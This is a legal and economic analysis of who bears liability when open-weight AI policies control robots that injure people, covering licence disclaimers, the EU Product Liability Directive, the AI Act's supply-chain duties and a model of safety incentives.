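The United States has no general exclusion like Article 2(2), but most legal scholars assume that open-source developers should be safe from lawsuits. Choi (2025) challenges that assumption in *Tainted Source Code*, arguing that it relies on the same reasoning as charitable immunity, an old rule that protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. Massachusetts adopted the rule in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. Most states abandoned it from the 1940s onward, partly because liability insurance had become affordable and judges saw no reason why a charity's good works should excuse the injuries it caused.

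Choi then looks at donated food and blood. When charitable immunity faded, legislators worried that fewer people would donate food. In 1977 California passed a law to protect donors, and within ten years every state had one, but none of them protected donors completely. A 1996 federal law shields anyone who donates apparently wholesome food in good faith, except for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. For blood, nearly all states rule out strict liability for infections but let patients sue for carelessness.

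Choi argues that people who donate code should be in a similar position. An injured person would have to prove gross negligence or a failure to meet professional standards, not just ordinary carelessness. Researchers would be exempt if they shared their code on platforms reserved for academic work. A lab that uploads a robot policy to a site where companies also look for products would not meet that condition.

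Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, applies the argument to AI models. Choi argues that liability should not depend on openness, whereas critics of open models have mostly disputed whether these models deserve the name "open source".

The most familiar defence of the developer is that people who pay nothing for a model should accept it as it is. That is fair to the robot maker, which chose a free model and could have tested it or bought another, but it is unfair to a visitor injured by the robot, because the visitor received nothing from the developer.

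A more serious reply is that developers may not be able to afford liability. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn in *Untangling AI Openness* that individuals and small teams cannot afford lawsuits, so broad liability could leave the field to large companies. The history of food donations is only partly reassuring. Choi cites a 2006 article that found no documented lawsuit against a food donor, before or after the federal law, but also reported that Wal-Mart had declined to donate because it feared liability. Developers could likewise stop publishing models for fear of lawsuits, even if nobody would have sued them.

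Developers of open models can neither see nor control what others do with them, so *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that broad duties of care implicitly favour closed models. This lack of control does not excuse a fault that was already in the weights at release. Choi adds that the people who maintain open-source components often know best how those components work and fail.

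Nobel and colleagues also see a perverse incentive. A developer that irrevocably releases a dangerous component can argue that it had no control over what followed, so the most dangerous kind of open release may carry the least legal risk, while a developer that publishes its safety tests gives plaintiffs evidence. For a robot policy, that would favour releasing the weights alone over releasing them with a frank model card.

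Some proposals would protect developers more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal that Wong wrote for the R Street Institute, a think tank. It would give developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, a broad shield against liability. A policy that moves a heavy arm near people is unlikely to count as lower-risk.

Choi's examples support liability for carelessness but not strict liability, because legislators made liability for both food and blood depend on fault. European law is similar. It exempts non-commercial software from strict liability and leaves negligence to the member states. Choi's argument is most persuasive against the belief that a free release ends all responsibility.

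American law also distinguishes between a charity and a business that gives things away. Under a 1965 edition of the Restatement that Choi quotes, a manufacturer that gives a product away in the course of its business is as liable as if it had sold it. But an official comment elsewhere in that edition would limit strict liability to sellers. A visitor could therefore sue the chip company for negligence as if it had sold the policy, but the company could dispute whether strict liability also applies.

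### What three licences provide

Nobel and colleagues note that open-source licences almost always disclaim warranties and liability. A warranty is a promise about a product, for example that it is fit for a particular purpose. The licences differ in ways that matter after an accident.

Physical Intelligence uses the Apache 2.0 licence for the code in *openpi*. Section 7 provides the work "as is", without warranties of any kind, and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate to use. Under section 8, no contributor is liable to the user for damages, whether the claim is for negligence, breach of contract or anything else. Both sections make an exception where the law requires otherwise, and section 8 gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples.

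Section 9 lets anyone who redistributes the work sell support or a warranty for it, but only in their own name. If they do, they must indemnify the original contributors, which means covering any liability the contributors incur because of that promise. If the robot maker guarantees to the warehouse that its robot will never touch a person, and the warehouse sues the developer over that guarantee, the robot maker would have to pay the developer's costs. The section does not cover the visitor's claim, because that claim comes from a defect in the policy, not from the guarantee.

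The MIT licence also provides the software "as is". It excludes liability for any claim or damages, without Apache's exception for what the law requires, and it contains no indemnity. Its wording is broader than Apache's because it is not limited to claims by the user, but a developer cannot use it to take away the rights of people who are not party to the licence.

The 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License goes further than either. It has a similar disclaimer, but it also requires the user to indemnify NVIDIA against third-party claims arising from the user's use or distribution of the model. It also restricts use, because a user who disables a safety guardrail in the model without replacing it with a substantially similar one, suited to the intended use, automatically loses the licence. That condition could prevent some accidents, but it is another reason to doubt that the model is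 open source in the sense of the Directive.

### Whom the clauses bind

A licence is an agreement between the developer and whoever uses the model under it. The robot maker is bound because it downloaded, changed and distributed the weights on those terms. The warehouse may be bound too if the robot maker passed the terms on in its sales contract. The visitor never saw the licence, and neither received nor gave up any rights under it.

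Under Article 15 of the European Directive, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. This would protect even a warehouse visitor who had signed a safety form waiving all claims against manufacturers.

American law reaches much the same result for injuries, but through different rules. Courts generally enforce disclaimers in software licences unless the terms are grossly unfair. But as Scott explains in a 2008 article cited by Choi, these disclaimers usually exclude liability outside the contract only when nobody was physically harmed. Under section 18 of the current Restatement on product liability, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid personal injury claim. In states that follow that section, even a robot maker's own engineer could rely on it if hurt while testing the policy.

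The words "as is" can still affect the visitor's claim indirectly, because a developer can cite them as evidence that it never presented the policy as ready for use around people. That evidence is weak if the developer's website shows the same policy handing parts to factory workers.

An indemnity doesn't affect the visitor's claim, but it can change who finally pays. Suppose the released weights were at fault, and the visitor collects 400,000 euros from a chip company whose licence contains an indemnity like NVIDIA's. National law might assign 300,000 of the cost to the chip company and 100,000 to the robot maker, but under the indemnity the chip company can demand the whole 400,000 from the robot maker.

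The robot maker could object that it agreed to cover claims about its own use of the model, not about the chip company's mistakes. American courts often require an indemnity to state clearly that it covers the protected company's own negligence. German courts can strike out unreasonable standard terms even between businesses. So the indemnity may not hold for claims over the chip company's own mistakes, but a small robot maker may not have the money to challenge it in court.

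### Recourse against small software companies

Under Article 12(2) of the Directive, a robot maker has no right of recourse against the developer of defective software if it agreed to waive that right and the developer was a small company when it placed the software on the market. In EU law, a small company has fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a subsidiary of a large carmaker would not qualify.

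Protection depends on the company's size at the date of release, so a start-up that has 30 employees when it releases a model keeps its protection for that version after growing to 200. It gets no protection for a new version released after it has outgrown the limit. The rule matters only for commercial developers, since others are not liable under the Directive anyway.

It is unclear whether an ordinary open-source licence contains such a waiver. Section 8 of Apache 2.0 excludes liability for damages of any character, and a developer could argue that this includes a robot maker's claim for reimbursement. The robot maker could answer that it is asking to share the cost of someone else's injury, not claiming damages of its own. A start-up that wants this protection should add a sentence to its licence that mentions recourse.

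Even a valid waiver only stops the robot maker from claiming against the start-up. Unlike an indemnity, it does not oblige the robot maker to pay more than its ordinary share. What each company finally pays can therefore depend on which one the visitor sues. If the visitor collects 400,000 euros from the robot maker, the robot maker cannot pass any of it on to the start-up. But if the visitor collects that sum from the start-up, the start-up can recover only the robot maker's ordinary share, which might be 100,000 euros.

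Large developers cannot rely on Article 12(2), which mentions only small companies. The better reading is that it requires every member state to honour a waiver of recourse in a small developer's favour and leaves other waivers to national law, not that it bans waivers in favour of large developers. Article 14 leaves recourse in general to national law, and Article 15 prohibits exclusions of liability only towards the injured person.

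### Business losses

Disclaimers protect developers most when nobody is hurt. Suppose a fault in the released weights makes the robots drop every tenth box. The Directive does not cover the 300,000 euros the robot maker spends on repairs and refunds, or the orders worth 500,000 euros that its customers lose.

Under the economic loss rule in American law, a company generally cannot sue outside a contract for purely financial harm, and the sales code that most states have adopted lets sellers disclaim the usual implied warranties. A robot maker that downloaded the policy under Apache 2.0 or the MIT licence would therefore probably recover nothing from the developer. European courts may be stricter about standard terms, particularly if the developer knew of the fault and concealed it, but a robot maker that paid nothing and accepted the policy "as is" still has a weak claim.

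The warehouse is in a different position because it bought the robot. Its claim depends on its contract with the robot maker, which cannot escape liability just by citing the developer's licence. If the robot maker promised that the robot would move 600 boxes an hour, it must keep that promise even though it received no guarantees about the policy. The robot maker can limit its liability in the sales contract, pay another company for a supported version of the policy, or buy insurance.

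### The warehouse accident with a free policy

In the accident, free release affects the developer's liability only if a fault in the released weights caused the injury. If fine-tuning, the force limiter or the raised speed limit caused it, the developer would normally not be liable even if it had sold the policy.

The outcome in Europe depends on the developer and on how much money the robot maker has. The following table covers a case in which the developer would ordinarily bear 300,000 of the 400,000 euros and the visitor sues the robot maker first.

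| Developer | Robot maker can pay in full | Robot maker has only 50,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| University lab, outside the Directive | Visitor receives 400,000, and the robot maker bears it all | Visitor receives 50,000 |
| Chip company, with an indemnity in its licence | Visitor receives 400,000. The robot maker bears it all if the indemnity is valid, and otherwise 100,000 | Visitor receives 400,000, of which the chip company bears 350,000 |
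| Small start-up, with a recourse waiver | Visitor receives 400,000, and the robot maker bears it all | Visitor receives 400,000 only if the start-up can pay 350,000 |

The visitor fares worst when a lab's policy runs a poor company's robot. To recover the remaining 350,000 euros, the visitor must then prove that the lab was careless. If the lab recommended the policy for work alongside people but never tested it with someone walking up to the robot, the visitor has a reasonable case. If the lab labelled the weights as research material and reported testing them only in an empty room, the visitor will probably lose.

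In an American state that follows section 18 of the Restatement, the licence would not stop the visitor from suing any of the three developers. Strict liability is at least arguable for the chip company, because its business purpose makes the release look like commercial distribution. The visitor would probably have to prove negligence against the lab, and a state university might also have the immunity that protects public bodies. The robot maker remains strictly liable in every case, whatever it paid for the policy.

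## The EU AI Act's duties along the supply chain, and which robots they reach

The European Union's AI Act applies before anyone has been hurt. It requires companies to assess, document and monitor certain AI systems, and Article 25 divides this work along the supply chain. For a robot maker that builds on another company's policy, the most valuable part of Article 25 is the requirement that suppliers share information. For instance, the developer's tests may have shown that its policy overlooks people in dim light, which the robot maker cannot learn by reading the weights.

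Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It specified what suppliers must share but also removed machinery from the products Article 25 covers. The article will therefore benefit the maker of a surgical robot but not the maker of the warehouse robot.

Nobody has to comply with Article 25 yet. Under the amended text, which Osborne Clarke compares with the old one, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

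### What suppliers have to share

The Act places most of its duties on the provider of a high-risk system, who must manage risks, check the training data, keep logs, test the system's accuracy and robustness, monitor it after the sale and report serious incidents.

Article 25(3) covers AI systems that are safety components of toys, medical devices and other products listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I. The product's manufacturer is the provider of such a system if it sells the system with the product under its own name or adds the system under that name later. A company that sells surgical robots under its own brand is therefore the provider, even if another company trained the policy.

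Article 25(2) applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. Suppose a developer sells a complete control system for folding laundry, and a medical company adapts it to hand instruments to surgeons. The medical company becomes the provider, and the developer must help it comply. The European Commission's *Article 25* is an official copy of the current text and marks the passages the Omnibus amended.

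| Rule | 2024 text | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider's help, Article 25(2) | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance | The same, expressly including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation |
| Original provider rules out high-risk use, Article 25(2) | No duty to hand over documentation | No duty to cooperate or to hand over documentation |
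| Product manufacturer as provider, Article 25(3) | Applies to products in Section A | Same wording, but machinery has left Section A |
| Written agreement with suppliers, Article 25(4) | Covers AI systems, tools, services, components and processes | Also names AI models |

The mention of known failure modes matters most for safety because it leaves developers little room to argue, as they could under the old wording, that their lists of failed tests are not "necessary" information.

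But a developer can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Many developers will presumably do this, since it takes only one sentence. It should not work for a developer that advertises the system to hospitals, because under the Act a system's intended purpose also depends on its sales materials, and a statement that contradicts them is unlikely to count as clear.

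Read literally, the exception applies to all of paragraph 2, including the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. The developer in the laundry example would then remain a provider of a surgical system it had forbidden, which would be an odd result. The rest of the sentence containing the exception refers only to cooperation and documentation, so the better reading is that the exception removes only those duties.

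A downloaded policy is only a model, so it usually falls under Article 25(4) instead. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of anything built into it must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. Before the amendment, a developer could have argued that a file of weights was not one of the items listed.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't mention other AI models, but excluding general-purpose ones makes sense only if other models can count as components. An open model that only controls robots should therefore be exempt.

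### Agreements with unknown customers

Two companies can make a written agreement only if they know of each other, and a developer often doesn't know who has downloaded its weights. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a second paper for CERRE, Schnurr (2026) argues that a supplier should have duties under Article 25(4) only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, because otherwise rules written for high-risk systems could spread to suppliers of all kinds of digital services. Apple and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported the project and have an interest in how far these duties extend, although Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

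On this view, a developer that posts its model's weights for anonymous download would owe the robot maker nothing, even if the model were general-purpose. The licence is arguably a contract, but it doesn't concern any particular robot. But lawmakers deliberately excluded open general-purpose models from the exemption. If anonymous downloads never create a duty, that exclusion affects only developers that also have a separate deal with the robot maker.

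The developer could get around the problem by putting the agreement into the licence, which would state which documents it publishes, where it lists known failures and how a robot maker can ask questions. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models, may recommend voluntary contract terms under Article 25(4) and could write a set for open models. In December 2025 the Commission also promised guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

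The agreement entitles the robot maker to only some of the information it might want. Schnurr would tie each request to a specific duty under the Act, and would allow more questions about a component the more it influences the system's risks. A policy chooses nearly all of a robot's movements, so the robot maker could then ask a great deal about it, including which situations are missing from the training recordings and how it performed in tests near people.

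Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts, sharing test results under a confidentiality agreement, and letting a regulator or trusted third party check the most sensitive material. The Act may need further guidance, though, before a supplier can send information to a regulator rather than to the provider. With open weights, the model is not secret, so any dispute would mostly concern the recordings and the tests.

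Many policies also contain an older model for images and language that a third company trained. The robot maker may not know of that company. Schnurr therefore proposes that the robot maker ask the policy's developer for information, and that the developer ask its own supplier. Article 25(4) does not clearly require this, because it covers only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system.

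### How a policy becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) of the Act classifies AI in products as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before sale.

A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Omnibus narrowed the first part of this definition, so that a component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that systems meant solely for automation or convenience do not qualify.

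A policy for moving boxes is a safety component under the second half of the definition, because an arm that moves wrongly can injure someone. This is true even though the policy is meant for automation and has no safety function under the first half. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the similar example of lane assistance, which a carmaker may intend as a convenience but which can cause a collision if it steers the car unexpectedly. The draft also counts delayed output as a malfunction, which could matter for a robot maker that runs a policy on a slow computer.

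The second condition depends on the type of product. Some laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, technical standards the EU has officially recognised. According to the draft, the AI system can still be high-risk if the manufacturer uses this option. The recitals to the Omnibus confirm that manufacturers may keep using self-assessment.

For machinery, the second condition may exclude many policies. The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment only for listed categories, which include machines with self-evolving, machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions. A robot probably falls into a listed category if its maker relies on such a policy to slow the arm near people, but it may not if a conventional sensor and a force limiter protect people and the policy only moves boxes. "Self-evolving" also fits a robot that keeps learning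 after the sale better than one whose model weights stay fixed.

This gives robot makers a good reason to keep protection separate from the policy. Doing so would reduce their paperwork, and a conventional sensor is easier to test than a model with three billion weights. But if the sensor uses AI to detect people and stop the arm, the draft treats it as a clear example of a safety component.

Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for a law firm, advise manufacturers to document early why they do or do not consider an AI function a safety component, especially where assistance borders on safety-critical control. Their note dates from May, when the Commission published the draft. The draft is not binding, and it still treats machinery as part of Section A because it predates the Omnibus.

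### Six robots under one Act

The same policy could control robots covered by several different product laws. Except for the police robot's identification software, the table assumes that each AI system meets both conditions for a high-risk product.

| Robot | Where the Act lists it | Does Article 25 apply? | When the AI rules start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse humanoid | Machinery, Annex I, Section B | No | Through new machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |
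| Toy robot | Toys, Annex I, Section A | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | Medical devices, Annex I, Section A | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Drone | Civil aviation, Annex I, Section B | No | When the Commission writes the relevant aviation rules |
| Car | Motor vehicles, Annex I, Section B | No | When the Commission writes the relevant vehicle rules |
| Police robot that identifies people | Biometrics, Annex III | Yes, for the identification software | 2 December 2027, but a ban on some uses has applied since February 2025 |

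Article 2(2) treats the two sections differently. If an AI system is high-risk because of a product in Section B, only a few provisions of the Act apply to it directly. They include the classification rule and instructions to the Commission about future sector laws, but not the duties of providers, suppliers or deployers.

A **warehouse humanoid** is machinery, so its maker has to follow the machinery rules. The Act can still apply to another AI system in the same robot. If the warehouse uses the robot's cameras to evaluate how well its staff work, the software that does this is high-risk under Annex III, which covers the monitoring of workers. Article 25 applies to that software from December 2027, but not to the policy that moves the robot's arms.

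A **toy robot** is high-risk only if its AI could hurt someone and toy law requires an independent assessment. Under the Commission's draft, for example, a connected toy that recommends music is not high-risk. A policy that moves the limbs of a small plastic robot may not be high-risk either, if the motors are too weak to injure a child. A heavier robot with strong grippers could be high-risk because it could cause injury.

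Article 25 applies most clearly to **surgical robots**, because medical device law generally requires an independent assessment of them. The manufacturer is the provider under Article 25(3) and needs a written agreement with the policy's developer unless the open-source exemption applies.

The Commission could still reduce these duties for toys and medical devices. Under the new Article 2(13), it must identify by August 2027 any high-risk requirements it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 25 is among the provisions it may limit.

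For a **drone**, the aviation regulation governs design and production. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Omnibus added the same paragraph to seven of that regulation's articles. It requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under those articles for AI safety components. The instruction for machinery is stronger, because the new rules must reflect the requirements by a fixed date.

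Whether a drone's AI counts as a safety component also depends on its task. In the Commission's draft, a system that forecasts crop yields is not a safety component, but one that decides where to spray chemicals may be, because it could fail to detect people nearby.

A **car** is treated much like a drone. Vehicle law already requires approval before a car model goes on sale, and the Act leaves that procedure in place. A developer whose policy controls both a car and a surgical robot would have a duty under Article 25(4) to the robot's maker but not to the carmaker.

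The **police robot** shows that the Act classifies AI systems rather than whole machines. Software that identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database is high-risk because of its use, whatever machine carries the camera. The exception for Section B therefore doesn't apply to it. Confirming an officer's claimed identity doesn't count as remote identification.

Article 5 of the Act also prohibits the police from identifying people in public places in real time, with narrow exceptions such as searching for particular missing persons. If officers later run the software on recordings to search for a suspect, they generally need authorisation within 48 hours. It must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. If the robot knocks over a passer-by, the relevant safety rules are those for machinery,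 because none of the rules above governs how it walks.

Existing products can stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a surgical robot model in the EU before 2 August 2028, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The recitals don't specify whether replacing the robot's policy with a newer release is a significant change. It should count as one, at least if the new policy changes how the robot moves around people.

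### The machinery rules until August 2028

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, makers of warehouse robots follow the directive.

The Regulation places nearly all the duties on the robot maker, who must assess the machine's risks, design the machine to reduce them, compile technical documentation, carry out the appropriate conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. The risk assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse, so the maker should consider that a warehouse may want its robot to work faster.

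Some requirements already cover learning machines. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software that ensures a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep that data for a year. The robot must also have a log of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload.

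These records are meant to prove compliance to the authorities, but they could also help establish which policy was running when an arm struck someone. Whether they cover the policy again depends on whether it ensures a safety function. A robot maker that relies only on a conventional limiter for safety might keep a complete log of the limiter's software but no record of the policy's weights.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, as well as four articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 25 and also Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system,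 and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

The Commission might be able to go beyond the list, but it probably couldn't use its new power to recreate Article 25. That power covers health and safety requirements for machines. A duty on a software developer to share its test results would be a different kind of rule, and many developers are not manufacturers under the Machinery Regulation.

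To be sure that the new rules apply on 2 August 2028, the Commission has to adopt them by the beginning of April 2028, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have two months to object and can extend this by another two. Until the EU recognises standards for AI in machinery, a robot maker's system that follows harmonised standards under the AI Act will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

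### General-purpose models and motor commands

The Act separately imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, whatever product the model ends up in. These duties have been in force since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

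The Commission's two criteria are training compute above 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. The law firm Freshfields notes that an earlier draft set the compute threshold ten times lower.

A rough calculation shows how close robot policies come to the first criterion. A common rule of thumb for models of this kind is:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

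To reach 10²³ operations, a policy with three billion weights would need to process about 5.6 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides its data.

NVIDIA used 20,854 hours of human video for GR00T N1.7, or about 75 million seconds. If each second becomes 1,000 tokens, one pass through that video takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, a little over 1 per cent of the threshold. GR00T 2's recordings came to about 436,500 hours. At the same token rate and for a policy of the same size, one pass through them would take about 2.8 × 10²² operations, and four passes would exceed the threshold.

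These figures depend heavily on the assumed number of tokens, and they leave out the earlier training of the block that handles images and language. Still, they suggest that developers can no longer assume the largest robot policies are too small.

The second criterion excludes more policies. A policy that outputs only joint movements generates no language, images or video, even if one of its blocks began as a language model. Some policies also generate language by writing out the next step, such as "pick up the plate", but a model that writes only such steps hardly has the general abilities that the Act's definition requires. A model that controls a robot, answers questions and describes what its cameras show is much more likely to meet the definition.

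A versatile policy that produces only movements could arguably count as a general-purpose model. The Act defines such a model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks and to fit into many different systems, and a policy that folds laundry, loads dishwashers and assembles servers on a dozen robot bodies does both. The Commission's criteria are only indicative, but for now a developer that follows them can reasonably treat a movement-only policy as outside these rules. The image and language model inside the policy may well be a general-purpose model in its own right.

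If the policy does qualify, Article 53 requires four things of its developer:

- technical documentation for the authorities, including the training process and test results
- information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the training content.

Article 54 also requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Under the first duty, the authorities receive the documentation only if they ask for it, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

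An open-source developer is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. To qualify for the exemption, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024), the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that restricts how people use the model might not qualify. The duties on copyright and training content still apply to open models.

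The Act therefore excuses the developer of an open general-purpose policy from preparing information for robot makers in general (Article 53), but still requires a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk surgical robot (Article 25(4)). The two rules are compatible because a surgical robot justifies more questions than most products do. But the developer of an open policy needs this agreement only if the policy counts as general-purpose. An open policy that produces only movements could be just as dangerous in an operating theatre, yet its developer would be exempt under Article 25(4).

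### The argument over double regulation

Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap if both applied. Both require a risk assessment, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. A robot maker with 20 employees might have had to describe the same arm twice, in different terms, for authorities with different expectations. With one set of rules, it could spend more time on testing. Machinery inspectors also know far more than AI specialists about crushing forces and emergency stops, which matter in many robot accidents.

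The lawmakers also wanted protection to remain consistent with the AI Act. The new machinery rules must apply by the same day as the Act's rules for products, so the move should not cause further delay.

The first objection comes from the Omnibus itself, where another recital describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", because it addresses risks particular to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour. According to the recital, manufacturers can already integrate the AI checks into their existing risk and quality management. If so, the laws overlapped less than the case for moving machinery suggests. The lawmakers might answer that combining two laws still takes work, particularly for a small company without lawyers.

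A more serious objection is that some of the removed duties had no duplicate. The Machinery Regulation has no general counterpart to Article 25(4), so removing that duty saved robot makers no paperwork and left them with one less way to get information from developers. The effect is largest for policies that a developer sells or hosts, because the exemption would have covered many free policies anyway.

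The move also means that different rules apply to the same set of weights, depending on the robot. Suppose a developer sells one policy to a maker of surgical robots and a maker of warehouse robots, then finds that the policy sometimes fails to notice people who are kneeling. Its agreement with the surgical company should cover a fault like that, but it doesn't have to make such an agreement with the warehouse company, even though the fault and the likely injuries are similar. Sending both companies the same document would take almost no extra work.

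The machinery rules could also be delayed. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards and national authorities were not ready, and the machinery rules depend on further work by the same institutions. If the Commission misses its deadline, the AI requirements will apply to surgical robots in August 2028 but not to warehouse robots.

On balance, the argument about overlaps justifies moving the technical requirements into machinery law, but not leaving out the duty to share information. The EU could have kept that duty for machinery by adding one reference to Article 25(4).

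### The warehouse accident in 2029

Even if the visitor's accident happens in 2029, with the new machinery rules in place and covering the robot, neither those rules nor the AI Act entitles the visitor to any of the 400,000 euros. Compensation still depends on product liability and negligence.

A breach of the safety rules can help the visitor win such a claim, because it can trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply until August 2028, so before then the visitor could not base the presumption on them, but could base it on a breach of the Machinery Regulation.

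If the released weights were at fault, the authorities would first ask why the robot maker's tests had missed the problem. A developer that knew of the problem and did not disclose it would not have breached any duty under Article 25, because the robot is machinery. If the robot were surgical, the same failure to disclose could breach the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. Even then, it would not by itself prove that the weights were defective, though it would be useful evidence that the developer was careless.

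The new machinery rules should make the most difference in the fine-tuning version. The Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative of the system's intended use, and the machinery rules must reflect this. Recordings from an empty aisle are plainly unrepresentative of a warehouse with visitors. A breach would support a presumption that the robot was defective, and the visitor could recover damages from the robot maker without explaining how training erased the safe behaviour.

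The weak force limiter would breach ordinary machinery requirements, which applied long before the AI Act. The visitor could rely on the same presumption against the robot maker, whatever the authorities decided about the policy.

When the warehouse raises the speed limit, the outcome depends on the deployer's duties. A hospital that ignored the instructions for a high-risk surgical robot would breach Article 26, and that breach would help an injured person show that the hospital was careless. The machinery rules need not contain that duty, so the warehouse visitor would have to rely on national workplace safety law and the ordinary standard of care.

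## How each split of liability changes spending on safety

Liability rules decide who pays for the visitor's injury, and they also influence how much each company spends beforehand to prevent it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard economic theory. Suppose a company spends x on care, an accident then has probability p(x), and the accident causes harm h. The total cost to society is:

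x + p(x)h

The best level of care minimizes this sum. Beyond that point, another euro of care prevents less than a euro of harm. Under strict liability, the company pays both parts of the sum, so its cheapest level of care is also the best for society. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, the company will choose it and owe nothing.

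It is harder to get companies to spend enough on safety when two of them can reduce the risk. Under strict liability, their payments add up to the harm, so they cannot both pay for all of it. A developer that pays 60 per cent saves only 60 cents for each euro of harm it prevents, and the robot maker saves only 40 cents. If they act independently, both tend to spend too little on safety.

Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, describe two firms that dump waste in the same landfill and pay for the damage in proportion to their waste. Each extra load does more damage than the one before, and the other firm pays for part of the added damage, so both firms dump too much. Joint and several liability doesn't change this result as long as both firms can pay.

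### Why the split matters more when weights are free

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on the cheapest way to avoid harm, whoever the law made liable. In Shavell's model, two companies that act in concert similarly choose the best level of care, because together they bear the full cost.

In an ordinary sale, some of this bargaining happens through the price. A developer that has to pay for injuries can charge more for its policy. If the robot makers have to pay instead, they should be willing to pay more for a safer policy, provided they can recognise one. In Shavell's analysis of ordinary products, companies take the right amount of care even without liability if customers can see how risky each company's product is. If customers know only the average risk, no company can charge extra for a safer product, so without liability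 none spends anything on safety. Robot makers are closer to the second case, because they cannot tell how safe a policy is by reading its weights.

When a model is free to download, its developer has no price to raise and usually doesn't negotiate with the robot makers. The developer earns nothing extra from them by spending more on safety, and they have nobody to pay for a better model. An indemnity in the licence doesn't fund improvements to the weights either. The cost of harm therefore tends to stay where the law and the licence first put it, even if another company could prevent the harm more cheaply.

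### Fifty robot makers and one policy

Suppose fifty robot makers use the same free AI model. A flaw in the released weights causes an average of 40,000 euros of harm per maker each year, or 2 million euros across all fifty. The developer can remove the flaw for 600,000 euros a year. Each maker could instead patch its own copy for 50,000 euros a year, but none will, because the patch costs more than the harm it prevents.

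A force limiter costs each maker 10,000 euros a year and prevents 30,000 euros of other harm. The best outcome is for the developer to remove the flaw and every maker to fit a limiter. This costs 1.1 million euros a year and prevents 3.5 million euros of harm.

Both the developer and the makers are strictly liable, and everyone can pay. The courts cannot tell the two causes apart, so the developer pays a share s of all the harm and the makers pay the rest. The developer removes the flaw if this saves it more than it costs:

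s × 2,000,000 > 600,000, so s > 0.3

A maker fits a limiter if:

(1 − s) × 30,000 > 10,000, so s < 2/3

| Developer's share | Flaw removed? | Limiters fitted? | Spending on safety | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 1,100,000 | 0 | 1,100,000 |
| 1 | Yes | No | 600,000 | 1,500,000 | 2,100,000 |

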